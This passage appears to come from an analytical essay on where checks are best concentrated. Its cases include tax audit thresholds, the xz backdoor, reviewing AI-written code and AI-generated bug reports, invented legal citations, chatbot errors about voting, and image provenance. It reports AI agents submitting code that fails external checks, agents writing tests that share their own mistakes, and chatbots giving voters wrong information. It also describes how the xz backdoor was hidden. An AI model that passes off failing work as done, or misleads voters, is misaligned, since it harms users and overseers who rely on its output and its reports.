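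The harm is severe, and the speed seems justified. But public attention favours harms that people can see. A fake nude image shocks people who see it, whereas older applicants whom software ranks slightly lower receive an ordinary rejection letter. Attention also tends to follow the most recent scandal. Concern about election interference led platforms to check the identity of political advertisers, and the 2014 Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, prompted the Linux Foundation to fund a census of risky open-source projects.

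### When the label is out of date

Spain set its €6 million threshold in 1995 and had not changed it by 2007. Over those years the number of firms above it rose from 11,107 to 34,923, mainly because of nominal economic growth, while the number of staff in the unit stagnated. If staffing stayed constant, auditors had about a third as much time for each flagged firm in 2007 as in 1995. Better computer systems made up for some of this, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez say it is hard to tell whether the unit became more or less effective.

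The AI Act has a similar weakness. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the rules apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Its provider can keep selling copies even if many more employers adopt it and the harm it could do grows. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### When small losses add up

A threshold normally applies to one item at a time, but the loss that matters may be the total across many items. Spain's special tax unit covers only 2% of the firms that file corporate tax returns, and those firms report about 80% of taxable profits. The threshold may be less well placed than it looks, because these figures count only reported profits and the other 98% of firms have more room to misreport theirs.

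Firms just above the line report taxable profits of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% for firms just below it. If all the unmonitored firms reported 6% instead of 5%, their taxable profits would be a fifth higher, which would add about 4% to the national total. This is a crude estimate, because it applies a gap measured among medium-sized firms to very small ones, and some of the gap may come from other differences between the firms. Still, small firms can matter as a group even when none of them seems worth an auditor's time. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that extending the closer monitoring to smaller firms would bring substantial net benefits.

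### When an unflagged part feeds a flagged system

In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test computer had become slow, with failed ones taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor, hidden code that could let an attacker in, and described it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The backdoor was in xz Utils, a small compression library maintained by volunteers. *The XZ-factor*, from the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC), says Freund found it "more or less by accident".

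The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers. OpenSSH does not use xz directly. But Debian and several other versions of Linux modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and supervises other programs, and a systemd library depends on xz. On those systems, somebody who controlled xz could reach OpenSSH without changing its code. Almost 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

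The attacker spent more than two years preparing. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) dates the first small contributions, under the name Jia Tan, to late 2021. The lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, then came under sustained social pressure, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. The first release with the backdoor was on 24 February 2024, about five weeks before Freund's warning. When he gave it, the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight of the attacker's commits (saved changes), while most of the other activity looked like normal open-source work.

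An earlier attempt to identify critical open-source projects, the census that followed Heartbleed, gave each project a risk score out of 13, with up to 5 points for having few contributors in the past year. That term put xz in the bottom half, according to *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026). A measure like this can also make a project look healthier when an attacker joins as a second maintainer, as Jia Tan did at xz.

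The *criticality score*, a direct descendant of the census formula, has a different problem. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) describes the score as an attempt to represent every sign of a project's importance in a single number. Recent contributors and frequent changes count towards that number, so a finished library that rarely changes loses points however many systems rely on it.

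Asking companies what they depend on can also miss critical software. In *The Code the World Depends On* (2024), 15 technology makers reported using OpenSSL and nine reported using OpenSSH. The study did not trace those programs' own dependencies, and xz was not among the most popular dependencies it identified.

The obvious remedy, having each component inherit the flag of the system it feeds, multiplies the flags. If a flagged program uses five components, and each of those uses five more, down to a third level, up to 155 components inherit its flag. Many programs share components, which keeps the total down, but an organisation would still need some way to choose among the flagged components.

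The AI Act covers part of the supply chain. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the information and technical access needed to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so a library like xz would be exempt. The exemption has a good reason, because volunteers might stop publishing their work if it came with legal duties, and the provider remains responsible for the whole system. But the provider then has to know that the component is there and check it.

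### When the loss falls on somebody else

Collin would have had to do much of the work of checking changes to xz, while the owners of the affected servers would have suffered most of the damage. A volunteer in that position has little financial reason to flag a project as critical, and the companies that depend on it may not know they do. Officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, responded that "the burden of security shouldn't fall on an individual open source maintainer" and that companies using such software should contribute money or developers' time, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

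Legal categories can correct for this because they can be based on harm to people outside the company. The AI Act, for example, lists recruitment and credit as high-risk, even though a wrongly rejected applicant costs the software's provider very little. The correction is weaker where the provider applies the label, because a company that decides whether its own product is exempt saves money by deciding that it is. The rules for AI in products partly guard against this. Software for convenience or efficiency does not normally count as a safety component, but it does if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever purpose the provider intended.

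### The case for labels

An organisation that distrusted all labels could spread its checks evenly, but this may be much worse. If the company in the earlier example spread its $5,000 a day over all 10,000 outputs, it could afford only 50 cents of checking each. To prevent as much loss as checking the flagged outputs does, these brief checks would have to catch 58% of errors, when the full $10 check catches 80%. Software might manage that for simple facts, but a person with a twentieth of the time probably wouldn't. (Skimming did better in the earlier example of 8,000 emails because no email mattered more than another, and because skimming all of them took far more time than reading 400.)

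Some faults also require a minimum of effort to find. A reviewer who glanced at every change to xz would probably have passed all eight malicious commits, because the attacker took care to make them look ordinary. An expert who spent several days on the library might have had a chance of finding them.

Publishing the label has advantages too, even though it tells people where the threshold is. Italy told small firms and self-employed people the revenue above which their risk of an audit would fall. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) uses more than 26 million of their files from 2007 to 2016 and estimates that disclosure raised declared revenue by an average of 6.3% to 7.7%, compared with keeping the thresholds secret. The estimate comes from a model of how taxpayers respond, since nobody observed the same taxpayers under secret thresholds.

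Italian taxpayers clustered at the threshold just as Spanish firms did, but they escaped attention by reporting more revenue, whereas the Spanish firms did so by reporting less. Clustering therefore need not be a reason to keep a threshold secret if the authority can check less on the side where people behave better.

A published category also lets people plan and object. An employer can see from the AI Act's list that recruitment software will need human oversight, and a rejected applicant can point to the same list. The European Commission can amend the list if it is wrong. The 2015 census's formula was also public, so after the xz attack someone could go back to it and identify the term that had ranked the library too low.

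## Code review when AI writes most of the code

Software teams judge importance many times a day, whenever they choose which code changes an experienced engineer should read and which can go ahead once the automated tests pass. AI has made that choice harder by making code so cheap to write. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe AI-generated code as becoming "the dominant path to production". (They work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, so they have a stake in this.)

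Reviewing AI-written code can cost far more than producing it, as a rewrite of curl shows. Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. In November 2026 an outsider published a version that AI agents had rewritten in another programming language, Rust, reportedly for $8,600. Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, counted 340,000 lines in the result. If a reviewer read 300 lines an hour and cost $75 an hour, reading the whole rewrite would take about 1,130 hours and cost $85,000, about ten times as much as writing it. Both rates are guesses, but reading would still cost more than writing if the reviewer went five times as fast.

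Copying a finished program like curl is easier for an AI than most work, because the existing code and thousands of tests already specify the result. But other projects also have more code than their reviewers can read. *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that proposed changes to PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, nearly doubled in a year, while the number of contributors did not grow as much. Large organisations were already short of reviewers before AI agents began submitting changes, according to Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

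### What people, tests and scanners each catch

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, which shows the lines the change would add and remove. The reviewer works out what the change is meant to do and whether it does it. They also check whether it would damage other parts of the program and whether it belongs in the project. If they are satisfied, they *merge* it, which makes it part of the program.

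Tests mostly catch mistakes in situations that somebody thought of in advance. Scanners depend less on people anticipating problems. Some search the code, without running it, for known kinds of mistake, such as using memory after releasing it. Others, called fuzzers, feed the program vast numbers of malformed inputs and check for crashes. Once a project has set these tools up, running them on another change takes very little effort.

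They are weakest where the code runs smoothly and does the wrong thing. One flaw that came to light in 2026 concerned client certificates, which a program uses to prove who it is. An application could change its certificate, and curl's library might still reuse a connection opened with the old one, SecurityWeek (2026) reported. Nothing crashes when this happens. A test would reveal it only if somebody had thought of switching certificates between two requests. Human reviewers had missed it too, and the company that drew attention to it, Aisle, used its own AI platform to look for weaknesses in curl. (Aisle sells such tools.)

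Most of curl's flaws are not the memory errors that scanners are good at finding. Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026 by November.

Human reviewers have a different weakness. They mostly see the changed lines. Jarmak describes a reviewer looking at a short, tidy change from an AI agent after all the tests have passed. The reviewer may be unable to tell whether those tests covered the behaviour that matters, or which of the agent's decisions were riskiest. In a very large codebase, no person or machine inspects the whole system.

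Teams send their riskiest changes to reviewers, so reviewed code could contain more defects than unreviewed code even if every review helped. To measure the value of review fairly by counting later defects, teams would have to choose at random which changes get reviewed.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Cognition's benchmark, FrontierCode, measures whether a project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, would merge a change written by AI. In an earlier version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent got a copy of a real open-source project and one real problem to fix, and worked on it alone. The grading combined tests that the agent could not see with a list of criteria written by a maintainer. The criteria covered whether the change behaved correctly, left existing features working, was clean, and followed the project's conventions.

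Cognition released the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published when it announced the model the following month. So even one of the strongest public models falls well short of what maintainers would accept on these tasks.

The overall score doesn't separate changes that fail the tests from changes that work but a maintainer would refuse, so the missing half can't all be attributed to a gap between tests and review. The tasks are also harder than everyday work, and the main set in version 1.1 contained 100 of the hardest.

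Working code may still not be fit to merge, and an agent may also submit code that doesn't work. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an external check found that only 44% of its submissions solved the problem.

Untidiness hardly matters in a working script that somebody will use once. But according to Stenberg, programmers have written and rewritten the average line of curl's code about four times, and each of them had to understand what was there before changing it. A maintainer who merges confusing code saves time today, but whoever edits it next will need longer to understand it.

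FrontierCode's method would be hard to use as an everyday check. Its criteria come from people who know the project and have thought about what a good solution looks like. A maintainer who did that thinking for each incoming change would already have done much of the review.

### Where reviewers look

Teams usually concentrate review on code that handles payments or logins, keeps customers' data separate, or controls something that could injure people. Hosting services such as GitHub let a project name owners for particular files and block changes to them until an owner approves. A typical rule might require a senior engineer's approval for the payment code and any colleague's for the rest. This follows from the cost rule for a single check, since a mistake in the payment code is expensive enough to justify a senior engineer's time.

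Funders of outside audits make the same choice. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months on an audit of PHP commissioned by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. It found 27 issues, 17 of them relevant to security and three of those severe. The audit covered only the "most critical components" because there was no budget for the rest, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

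Concentrated checking seems to have worked for curl. In May 2026 Stenberg received a scan of curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The scan's report described curl as one of the most audited programs of its kind and rated flaws in its busiest parts as unlikely. The scan found none there, and curl's maintainers confirmed only one vulnerability from it, which was minor. This fits the idea that faults survive where fewer people look, though the scan may also have been less thorough where flaws seemed unlikely.

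Internal scripts, configuration files and test code can cause serious harm, but they tend to get less attention because customers never see them and a failure seems minor. A script that tidies up old files may have permission to delete customer records, and changing one line of configuration can switch off a login check that several people reviewed with care. In xz Utils, the attacker disguised part of the backdoor as test data. Reviewers have another reason to read the tests when an AI agent writes both the code and the tests, because an agent that misunderstands the task can build the same mistake into both, and the tests will pass anyway.

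Code from outside the organisation may have no obvious owner. IT staff at a large US power company found a copy of curl's library with known vulnerabilities in a Windows system folder and asked the project to upgrade it. Stenberg (2026) had to refuse because thousands of Windows applications use the library, many install their own copy, and only whoever built that particular copy could replace it safely. The company's scanner had worked, but the staff still had to find out which application the file belonged to.

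Even volunteer projects that much of the world depends on are short of reviewers. The foundation that supports PHP has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

### What bug reports cost the people who receive them

Anyone can report a security flaw to an open-source project, and the maintainers must then check whether it is real. AI has made such reports much easier to produce. At first many were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". In one week of December 2025, the curl project received six reports, of which two were plainly slop and one was a real problem. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, mentions spending many hours that week on possible security issues. The project later closed its bug bounty, which had paid people for finding flaws.

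Then, around March 2026, the reports became good, and the maintainers' workload went up. By late May more than one arrived every day, four to five times the rate of 2024. According to Stenberg, each report can require the maintainers to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, trace when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. They can stop after the first step if a report is false, but a true one may need all of them, so better reports can take more of their time than bad ones. Stenberg was spending nearly every working day on them.

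Few of the reports turn out to describe a security flaw. The table draws on Stenberg's blog and two of his weekly emails, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* and *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

| 2026 | Source of the reports | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Everyone who wrote in during one week | 7 | 1 |
| May | Scan by Anthropic's Mythos | 5 | 1 |
| June | A security engineer's week of work, probably with OpenAI's models | 22 | 1 at the time of writing |
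| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

curl had asked for the November scan, and Anthropic ran it on its own machines. The cost to the project came afterwards. The maintainers worked for days to reach a first verdict on the 45 reports. Besides the five vulnerabilities, all minor, they found 36 ordinary bugs and three reports that described no bug at all. The last report had the matter backwards, and following its advice would have created the very flaw it warned about. When Stenberg described the results, eleven of the 41 real problems still needed fixing. The scanner had suggested repairs for several, but a person usually had to write the final one. (Some of the rejections reflect a stricter standard, since curl now dismisses far-fetched risks that it might once have classed as minor vulnerabilities.)

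In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Within days they were reviewing queued changes and working again on neglected parts of the code. Stenberg writes that the reports had "sucked all the air out the room". So checking old code had been taking reviewers away from new code, which can introduce more vulnerabilities if it isn't checked.

Companies that depend on curl did not pay for more reviewers. Customers with support contracts kept their support through the pause, and Stenberg thought this might persuade worried companies to buy a contract. None did, which he took to mean that they weren't worried. But they may each have expected the project to cope without their money.

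The reports do make curl safer. The release planned for 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and the maintainers brought it forward because one vulnerability was so serious. They had published only two others with the same severity rating since 2021.

### Old flaws in PHP

In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the same flaw some weeks later, also using AI. There were two flaws in all, and they let a stranger run code on almost any server that used PHP. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that they had been there for more than a decade.

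The two flaws were in memory management and error handling, which almost every request to a PHP website uses. This suggests that faults don't collect mainly in neglected parts of the code. The flaws went undetected through years of heavy use because ordinary use doesn't trigger them and because, before AI made the search easier, few people had the time and skill to look for them.

But PHP's developers already knew about one of the flaws. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that a core developer noticed it in 2024 while fixing another problem from the Quarkslab audit. Somebody suggested how an attacker might use it, but nobody could find a way that worked, and clearer problems took priority. Putting those problems first was sensible while a working attack seemed unlikely, but that estimate became outdated once researchers with AI could build one. The team had still tried to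 fix the flaw, but the work stalled for months because its members could not agree how. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both its decision-making and its lack of resources.

How much credit the AI deserves is disputed. OpenAI presents the episode as evidence that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif says that it used only publicly available models, and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. If Calif is right, capable attackers could have done the same, and Wiz's independent discovery also suggests this. Whittaker notes that Amazon reported some attacks that used the flaws before the repairs came out on 21 October, although the foundation's director had said two days after the release that there was no evidence of any. By the end of October the expected wave of mass attacks had not come, but millions of websites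 and servers remained unrepaired.

### Could AI review every change?

AI may soon read every change to every program, including the scripts and configuration files that people skip. curl already uses two AI reviewers alongside human ones on pull requests, and Stenberg says the project would merge worse code without the AI reviewers. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI scans of curl's existing code led to 200 to 300 fixes.

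Reading all the code brings coverage to 100%, but a reviewer can still miss bugs. In May, Mythos read all 178,000 lines of curl's main code and reported five vulnerabilities, of which one was real. At that point curl was on course for about thirty vulnerabilities in the first half of the year. By November the project had confirmed 81. Some of the later ones may be in newer code, but probably not most. Each thorough search has missed vulnerabilities that the next one found. An AI reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may also overlook that model's mistakes.

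An AI reviewer also has to be able to block a change. If it can only comment, a busy programmer can merge the code anyway.

A reviewer can read every line of a change without knowing what it was meant to do, which is a harder problem. Three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos reported were limitations that curl's documentation already described. The maintainers had chosen this behaviour, and the model misclassified it as a mistake. The backwards report in November was worse because it described the correct behaviour as the flaw.

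AI reviewers can pick up some of this from what people write down. Unlike older scanners, they can detect when code doesn't do what the comment beside it says. They can also find unclear documentation, which turned out to be the subject of several reports to curl last spring. Recording the code's purpose therefore makes every later check easier, whether a person or a machine does it.

Sometimes, though, nobody has settled the purpose yet. PHP's developers had several possible repairs for the flaw they found in 2024. One would have stopped some existing programs from working, another would have made it easier to take a server offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions written by other people. An AI could have checked that each repair fixed the flaw, and perhaps estimated how many websites each would disrupt, but somebody still had to decide which of PHP's users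 would be worse off.

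## Fact verification and provenance analysis

PHP's developers had to agree on what their code should do before anyone could tell which repair was right. Fact checkers can usually skip that step, because whether a court decided a case or when a state's voter registration deadline falls doesn't depend on anybody's intentions. They have trouble finding the evidence, and finding it for enough claims to make a difference.

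### The steps of checking a claim

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot how to vote, and it replies, "Registering is easy. You can do it online until October 5, and polls in your county close at 8 p.m." A human or automated fact checker first splits the reply into claims. The first sentence is an opinion, which leaves one claim about the deadline and another about closing time. Splitting can lose context, since nobody can check "polls close at 8 p.m." without knowing the county and the election.

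The checker then chooses which claims to check. A wrong deadline could keep the voter from voting, so the checker probably starts there. Next, the checker looks for evidence, ideally on the state's election website. An old news article may give the deadline for the last election, and a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake. Finally, the checker judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is inconclusive.

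A false claim is caught only if all four steps succeed. Suppose splitting preserves 95% of false claims, and the checker selects 60% of those, finds the right evidence for 85% of the selected ones, and judges 90% of those correctly. The checker then catches 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 44% of false claims, even though it is right 90% of the time when it has the right evidence. Most of the missed claims are lost at selection. If the checker selected every claim, it would catch about 73% of the false ones.

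Programs can check facts for much less than people charge. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one called SAFE. It uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search Google for each one and judge whether the results support it. This cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76.

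If SAFE and the annotators were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE judged about 93% of the facts correctly. That is an upper estimate, because they will sometimes have made the same mistake. The annotators were crowd workers, so the result is weak evidence of how SAFE would compare with a specialist. Still, today's models are probably better at the task, and at $0.19 per output, the company with 10,000 outputs a day could check all of them for $1,900 a day.

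Checks take more work when the evidence is hard to reach. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* introduces a benchmark for AI agents that look up legal citations. The agents are improving but still make too many mistakes for work in which a single invented case can cause serious trouble. Lack of access to court records also limits the agents, as it limits people who cannot afford a lawyer.

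### Choosing the wrong claim to check

A lawyer who cites a decision to support an argument implies that the decision exists, that any quoted words appear in it, and that it supports the argument. Software can look up the decision in seconds and search it for the quotation, but somebody normally has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the argument.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, Leiske v. Kidd, in which a lawyer learned that his brief quoted words that did not appear in the real decisions it cited. After the quotations were challenged, he removed the quotation marks but kept an inaccurate description of what the courts had decided, which mattered more to his argument. In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

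Errors like his may be a growing share of the total. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). We would expect this if lawyers check only whether a case exists. Such checks remove invented cases but leave misdescribed ones, whose share of the errors then rises even if AI tools misdescribe cases no more often than before.

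### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

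Even so, the problem may be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

The recent figures are probably too low, though, because cases reach the database late. The four quarterly counts add up to 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 cases must date from before 2026. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added about 230 of the older cases (about 25%) after that. If the third quarter of 2026 gains even half as much, most of its gap with the first quarter will disappear, unless the first quarter keeps growing too.

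There is also some reason to doubt the explanation. Princeton CITP found that free and cheap models are probably not getting better at avoiding invented cases, and people without a lawyer tend to use those models. A fall in the count could mean that judges and opponents are overlooking more errors, because a distorted account of a real decision is harder to spot than a decision that doesn't exist.

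No one can calculate an error rate from the database's count. The database covers decisions in which a judge discussed the problem, some of which ended in a warning. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that the other side noticed but the judge never mentioned. It also doesn't count the filings that used AI without trouble.

### Who files them

Most of the people caught had no lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database in October 2026. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The share was about the same a year earlier, when Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 160 US cases involving people representing themselves and 114 involving lawyers.

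Pfefferkorn also looked up the lawyers' employers. The 114 cases involved 129 firms and other offices, and 90% of these were either lawyers practising alone (65) or firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (51). Only 11 firms were larger, although two of them had more than a thousand lawyers. Two were government offices, and there were no prosecutors.

The predominance of small practices on the list does not by itself show that formal review works, although large firms and public offices usually have more of it. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small practices, so they would fill most of the list even if every firm were equally careless. A fair comparison would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. Large firms may also be better at settling an error quietly before a judge writes about it, and small firms differ from large ones in workload and support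 staff as well as in review.

Formal review doesn't prevent every mistake. The lawyer in the Delaware case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and Brinsa notes that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In England, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service cited an invented case to the High Court, where two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). An office that flags only work done with a chatbot could easily miss an AI answer at the top of search results.

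Answers from tools built for lawyers still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist research tools gave answers with invented or false content 17% to 33% of the time. Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 US entries that named a product sold to lawyers, although most entries did not identify the tool.

### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

Suppose a brief cites 15 decisions, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs four minutes to open and skim each one. The check costs $300. Among the US entries in which lawyers had to pay, the median payment was $3,000. If that payment were the only loss, and the check always prevented it, checking would save money only if the chance of having to pay without it exceeded 10%.

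The real loss is usually larger. Clients may leave, and a court can suspend a lawyer, as the Ninth Circuit did for six months in a June 2026 case. The largest payment in the US data was about $110,000, but most of the lawyers' entries record neither a payment nor a professional sanction. The opposing side also often has to spend time searching for decisions that don't exist.

Cost explains much less about what gets checked when the question is only whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project for doing this. A lawyer who had used one on every citation could have avoided the best-known kind of failure, citing cases that don't exist, for almost nothing. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong, and also points to busy caseloads and personal difficulties.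 In terms of the cost rule, these lawyers put the probability of error near zero, so even a free check would not seem worth the trouble.

In court, the opposing lawyer gains by finding a false citation, so they have a reason to look up every case that matters. Most other channels lack this safeguard. For example, nobody has a comparable reason to check a letter from an energy supplier or a chatbot's reply to a voter.

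### What chatbots told voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that by late October the test covered 151,872 answers to common voter questions in 63 closely fought races. The platforms differed widely in accuracy, and there were large gaps between English and Spanish answers.

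NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect Claude to their own software. Most voters use the website or the app. The testers replied that they got similar results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Even if Anthropic is right, answers from the developer interface can still reach voters through other companies' products.

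Other tests produced different figures, mostly because they counted different things.

| Test in 2026 | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Wrong or outdated answers on voting logistics | 14% |
| ISD, September | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated answers to general questions in English | 29% |
| ISD, September | The part of that 29% that could meaningfully mislead a voter | 12% |
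| Forum AI, May | Answers about elections with at least one factual error | nearly 36% |

The second and third rows come from ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), and the last from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its questions were probably harder than average. The narrower measures from ISD and Innovating for the Public Good are close, at 12% and 14%. That makes it more believable that roughly one answer in eight could mislead a voter, although the two tests did not use the same questions or states.

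A company cannot have people check every such answer. At three minutes each, checking the 151,872 answers in the test by hand would take about 7,600 hours, and the platforms answer far more questions than that. Estimating the error rate takes much less time. Checking about 4,600 randomly chosen answers, or 230 hours of work, would be enough to estimate a rate of 14% to within one percentage point either way. The company would then know roughly how large its problem is, but nearly all the wrong answers would remain in place.

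Companies can flag the whole subject instead. Anthropic bans the use of Claude for deceptive campaigns, voter fraud and misleading information about voting, and enforces the ban partly with classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations automatically. These classifiers look for people who misuse the model and don't check whether it gave an honest voter the right deadline.

A simpler remedy is for AI tools to send voters to their state's election website, which leaves the checking to voters but makes it easy. The States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI pointed people to authoritative election information less than half the time.

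### Mathematics that a computer can check

Automated checks are most convincing in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Alex Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. An expert referee could easily need longer than that to read one manuscript properly.

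The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checkable proofs, noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code of this kind. That is around 325 manuscripts. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Running the program takes little effort, and it checks the last line as strictly as the first.

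The other 400 or so manuscripts depend on readers to find errors. When OpenAI released the collection, it warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

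The faulty argument almost certainly had no complete formal proof, because a proof checker would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. The two dependent papers could have had some proof code if that code assumed the first paper's result. A checker accepts stated assumptions, so readers still have to examine what a proof assumes.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this is weak evidence of how many of the manuscripts are wrong. Somebody can notice a sign error in a prominent result within a day, but experts would need far longer to read the rest. The manuscripts with complete formal proofs don't have this problem, provided the formal theorem is the intended one.

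The episode also shows why a check is worth more on a result that others build on. In the cost rule, the loss from an error in the first paper includes the damage to both dependent papers. If OpenAI could afford to formalise only some of its results, the ones with the most dependants would be a sensible place to start. (The same reasoning would have put xz much higher on a list of libraries to review.)

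Few other claims can be checked this way. There are no formal rules for deciding whether a cited court judgment supports an argument, and a polling place can change the week before an election.

### Three ways to trace a file

A picture's origin doesn't establish whether it shows what its caption describes. A real photograph can have a false caption, and an AI-made diagram may be accurate. Similarly, a judge can't use an AI detector to find out whether a legal brief states the law correctly.

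One method attaches a signed record of origin. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a camera or an AI tool creates an image, it can record which device or program made the image and when. It then computes a short fingerprint of the image and signs the fingerprint and the record together with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed one pixel of the image or one word of the record.

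A valid signature proves that the holder of the key vouched for this record and that the file has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. Its value also depends on the signer keeping the key safe and telling the truth. The record is easy to lose because it is usually stored as metadata, extra information kept alongside the picture. A screenshot copies only the picture, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload.

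Watermarks are harder to lose than metadata because they are part of the picture. The AI tool shifts many pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. In 2026 OpenAI arranged to add Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, alongside C2PA records. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* explains that SynthID can hold up through screenshots and other changes, while metadata can provide more information.

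A watermark shows that a file probably passed through a particular company's tool, but reveals little about who made it or why. Someone who uses an AI editor to remove a speck of dust from a real photograph may get back a watermarked file. Heavy editing or redrawing the picture with another model can weaken the watermark. The makers of freely available models cannot force users to add one.

Statistical detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the file. Engineers train a program on many real and AI-made examples until it can tell them apart by small regularities, such as traces a generator leaves in audio or skin texture. The program then estimates the probability that a new file is AI-made. Compression can wipe out the traces, and a new generator may leave different ones.

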